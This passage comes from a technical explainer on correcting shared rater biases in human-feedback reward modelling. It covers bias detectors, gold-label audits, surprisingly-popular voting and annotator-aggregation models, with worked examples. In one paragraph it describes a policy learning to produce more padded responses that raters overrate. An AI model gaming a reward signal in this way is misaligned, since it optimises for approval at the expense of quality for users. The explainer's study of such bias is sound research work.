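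$$\kappa=\sigma\big(k\,(t-D)\big)$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\kappa$ changes around it. With $t=0.5$ and $k=10$, a suspicious choice with $D=0.9$ gets a $\kappa$ of 0.02, and an unsuspicious one with $D=0.1$ gets 0.98.

The effect is easiest to see for a single pair of responses. Suppose a share $w$ of raters picks the biased response, with rationality $\kappa_b$, and the rest pick the better one, with rationality $\kappa_g$. Starting from equal rewards, the biased choices pull the rewards apart with strength $w\kappa_b$ and the others pull the opposite way with strength $(1-w)\kappa_g$. The loss has a single minimum, so the better response ends up ahead exactly when

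$$(1-w)\,\kappa_g>w\,\kappa_b$$

If biased choices outnumber good ones by three to one, the good choices win only if $\kappa_g$ is more than three times $\kappa_b$. When $\kappa$ is the same for all comparisons, the majority wins whatever the value of $\kappa$.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. They paired a right answer with a typical biased one and simulated the labels rather than collecting them from people. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model that had answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training.

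| Biased labels per good label | Accuracy with fixed $\kappa$ | Accuracy with varying $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These gains are large, and they occur when most labels are wrong, a condition under which robust losses fail. But the detector's task is easy. Every pair contains one right answer and one biased answer, so detecting the more biased one also identifies the right one. A developer with such a detector could train on its outputs instead of the human labels.

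The results also depend on the detector's accuracy. The language model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point on the four where the detector was close to guessing.

A detector that shares the raters' bias performs worse than chance because it rates the biased choice as reasonable and the better choice as suspicious. This makes $\kappa_b$ larger than $\kappa_g$, so the biased response gets the higher reward even if raters are evenly split. The risk is realistic because language models learn from human text and preferences. To correct such reversals, Horter and colleagues checked the detector against 20 labelled examples of each bias and flipped its outputs where they pointed the wrong way. They also chose $t$ and $k$ using data with known answers, so the method relies on a few gold labels as well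 as the detector.

Their test of robustness to detector errors doesn't cover this danger. They added random noise to the detector's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the correction still helped more than it hurt on average. Random noise leaves the detector right more often than wrong, whereas a shared bias can make it wrong on nearly every pair of a certain kind.

If every rater picks the biased response, even a perfect detector can't recover the right order. Lowering $\kappa$ gives those choices less influence, but there are no opposing choices to outweigh them.

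Another approach is to model what raters believe. Shah and colleagues suggest inferring people's beliefs in future work. In the earlier example of an answer with a false date, seven raters missed the mistake and gave 80, while three noticed it and gave 20. Suppose the developer also asks each rater whether the date is right and what score the answer would deserve if it were wrong. If all ten say 20 to the second question, the developer can look up the date and replace the seven mistaken scores with 20. The developer then only needs outside information about a fact, which is often easier to check than quality. This method can correct errors that come from false beliefs, but not a liking for long answers that doesn't depend on any belief.

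### Gold labels on an audited sample

The most direct method is to collect more accurate judgments for a small sample. Suppose experts with enough time give a gold label $g(x)$ to each response in a random sample, and their errors average to zero. The difference between the ordinary raters' average and the gold label, $\bar y(x)-g(x)$, then equals $c(x)$ on average, up to an additive constant. The developer fits a simple function $\hat c(x)$ to these differences by least squares, subtracts it from all the ordinary ratings, and trains the reward model on the result.

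Suppose a developer has ratings for 10,000 responses and audits 100 short ones and 100 long ones.

| | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 70 | 75 |
| Average gold label | 70 | 60 |
| Estimated shared bias | 0 | 15 |
| Corrected average | 70 | 60 |

If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, each estimate of bias has a standard error of 2. Correcting the ratings of long responses reduces the expected squared error in their average from 225 to about 4. Two hundred labels are enough to estimate the two biases, though they would be far too few to train a reward model.

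Gold labels also make it possible to separate the undeserved credit raters give to length, $\gamma$, from the real value of length and of the merits that accompany it, which regressions on features can't do. A gold label includes that real value, so subtracting it from the ratings leaves only the undeserved credit. Regressing the differences on length then estimates $\gamma$.

The same idea works for pairwise comparisons. After a reward model is trained on ordinary comparisons, experts choose the better response in a sample of pairs. A logistic regression then predicts their choices from the reward model's score difference $\Delta\hat r$ and the difference in length. The coefficient on length will be negative if the reward model scores longer responses too highly.

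The correction fails when the errors depend on something $\hat c(x)$ leaves out. Suppose half the long responses are padded and overrated by 30 points, while the other half are substantive and rated correctly. The average bias is still 15, and the audit table looks the same. Subtracting 15 leaves the padded responses 15 points too high and puts the substantive ones 15 points too low. A substantive response that deserves 75 falls to 60, below a short one that deserves 65.

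Training can then make the estimate out of date. The padded responses are still overrated, so the policy learns to produce more of them. Once nine in ten of its long responses are padded, their average bias is 27 points, but the correction is still 15. Lamparth and colleagues' theorem applies here too, because it holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every audited response. Auditing fresh samples of the policy's output would catch the change, but every round would need new gold labels.

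The gold labels must be free of the bias. Experts who also like long answers would give the padded responses 75, and the audit would not detect the bias. On matters of taste, there may be no better source of labels.

Several of the methods above make limited use of outside labels. Huang and colleagues used a benchmark's labels to find the best multiplier, and Horter and colleagues used their outside labels to repair the detector. Neither group estimated raters' shared error by subtracting gold labels from human ratings, so their results provide little evidence of how many labels that would take in practice.

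### Asking raters what others will choose

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" vote, which can help find any raters who know better than the majority. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The winner is the answer that more people choose than the group predicted.

Suppose that 95% of raters choose a padded response when it is better, and 65% choose it when it is worse. A majority vote would choose the padded response in both cases. Now suppose raters also predict how others will vote, knowing these two rates but not which case they are in. Each rater's prediction of the padded response's vote share then lies between 65% and 95%. If the padded response is worse, it gets 65% of the votes against an average prediction of about 78%. The concise response therefore gets 35% against a predicted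 22%, which makes it "surprisingly popular", and it wins. If the padded response is better, it gets 95% of the votes against an average prediction of about 82%, and it wins.

The method gets its outside information from raters who know how others err. If padding fools every rater, the padded response gets every vote whether it is better or worse, so the votes contain no information about quality. The method also assumes there is a right answer. When people differ only in taste and overestimate how common the majority's taste is, the minority's favourite can win even though nobody has made a mistake.

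Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the vote on questions with answers they could check, such as whether a given city is the capital of its state. They did not test it with reward models. Their results may not carry over to rating chatbot responses, because raters would have to make a separate prediction for every pair and may have little idea how others judge unfamiliar material.

### Aggregating labels when annotators err together

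Another family of methods uses only the labels to estimate how reliable each annotator is. The classic version, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for doctors' assessments of patients, treats the true labels as unknown and gives each annotator their own error rates. It alternates between estimating the true labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and estimating each annotator's error rates from those labels.

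The model assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and the two labels are equally likely beforehand, then under this assumption the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are $(0.7/0.3)^5$, or about 69 to 1. If the annotators always make the same mistakes, the true odds are still 7 to 3.

Shared bias can also make the method give the most weight to the wrong raters. Suppose three raters always choose the longer response, two others choose the better one 90% of the time, and length is unrelated to quality. Because the first three always agree, the best explanation under the independence assumption is that the longer response is correct and those three never make mistakes. The two accurate raters choose the longer response only half the time, so the method estimates that they are guessing and gives their ratings no weight.

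Later models relax the assumption by adding a second hidden variable that influences several raters at once, or by grouping raters who err together. This prevents the ratings of three people who share a habit from counting as three independent pieces of evidence. In the example, such a model could fit one factor to the choices of the first three raters and another to those of the other two. It could not identify which factor is quality, because swapping the factors' names leaves the probability of every label unchanged.

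The developer could identify the accurate group with a few gold labels on pairs where the groups disagree. If that group is right on 90% of such pairs, choosing whichever group is right more often on five of them will identify it 99% of the time.
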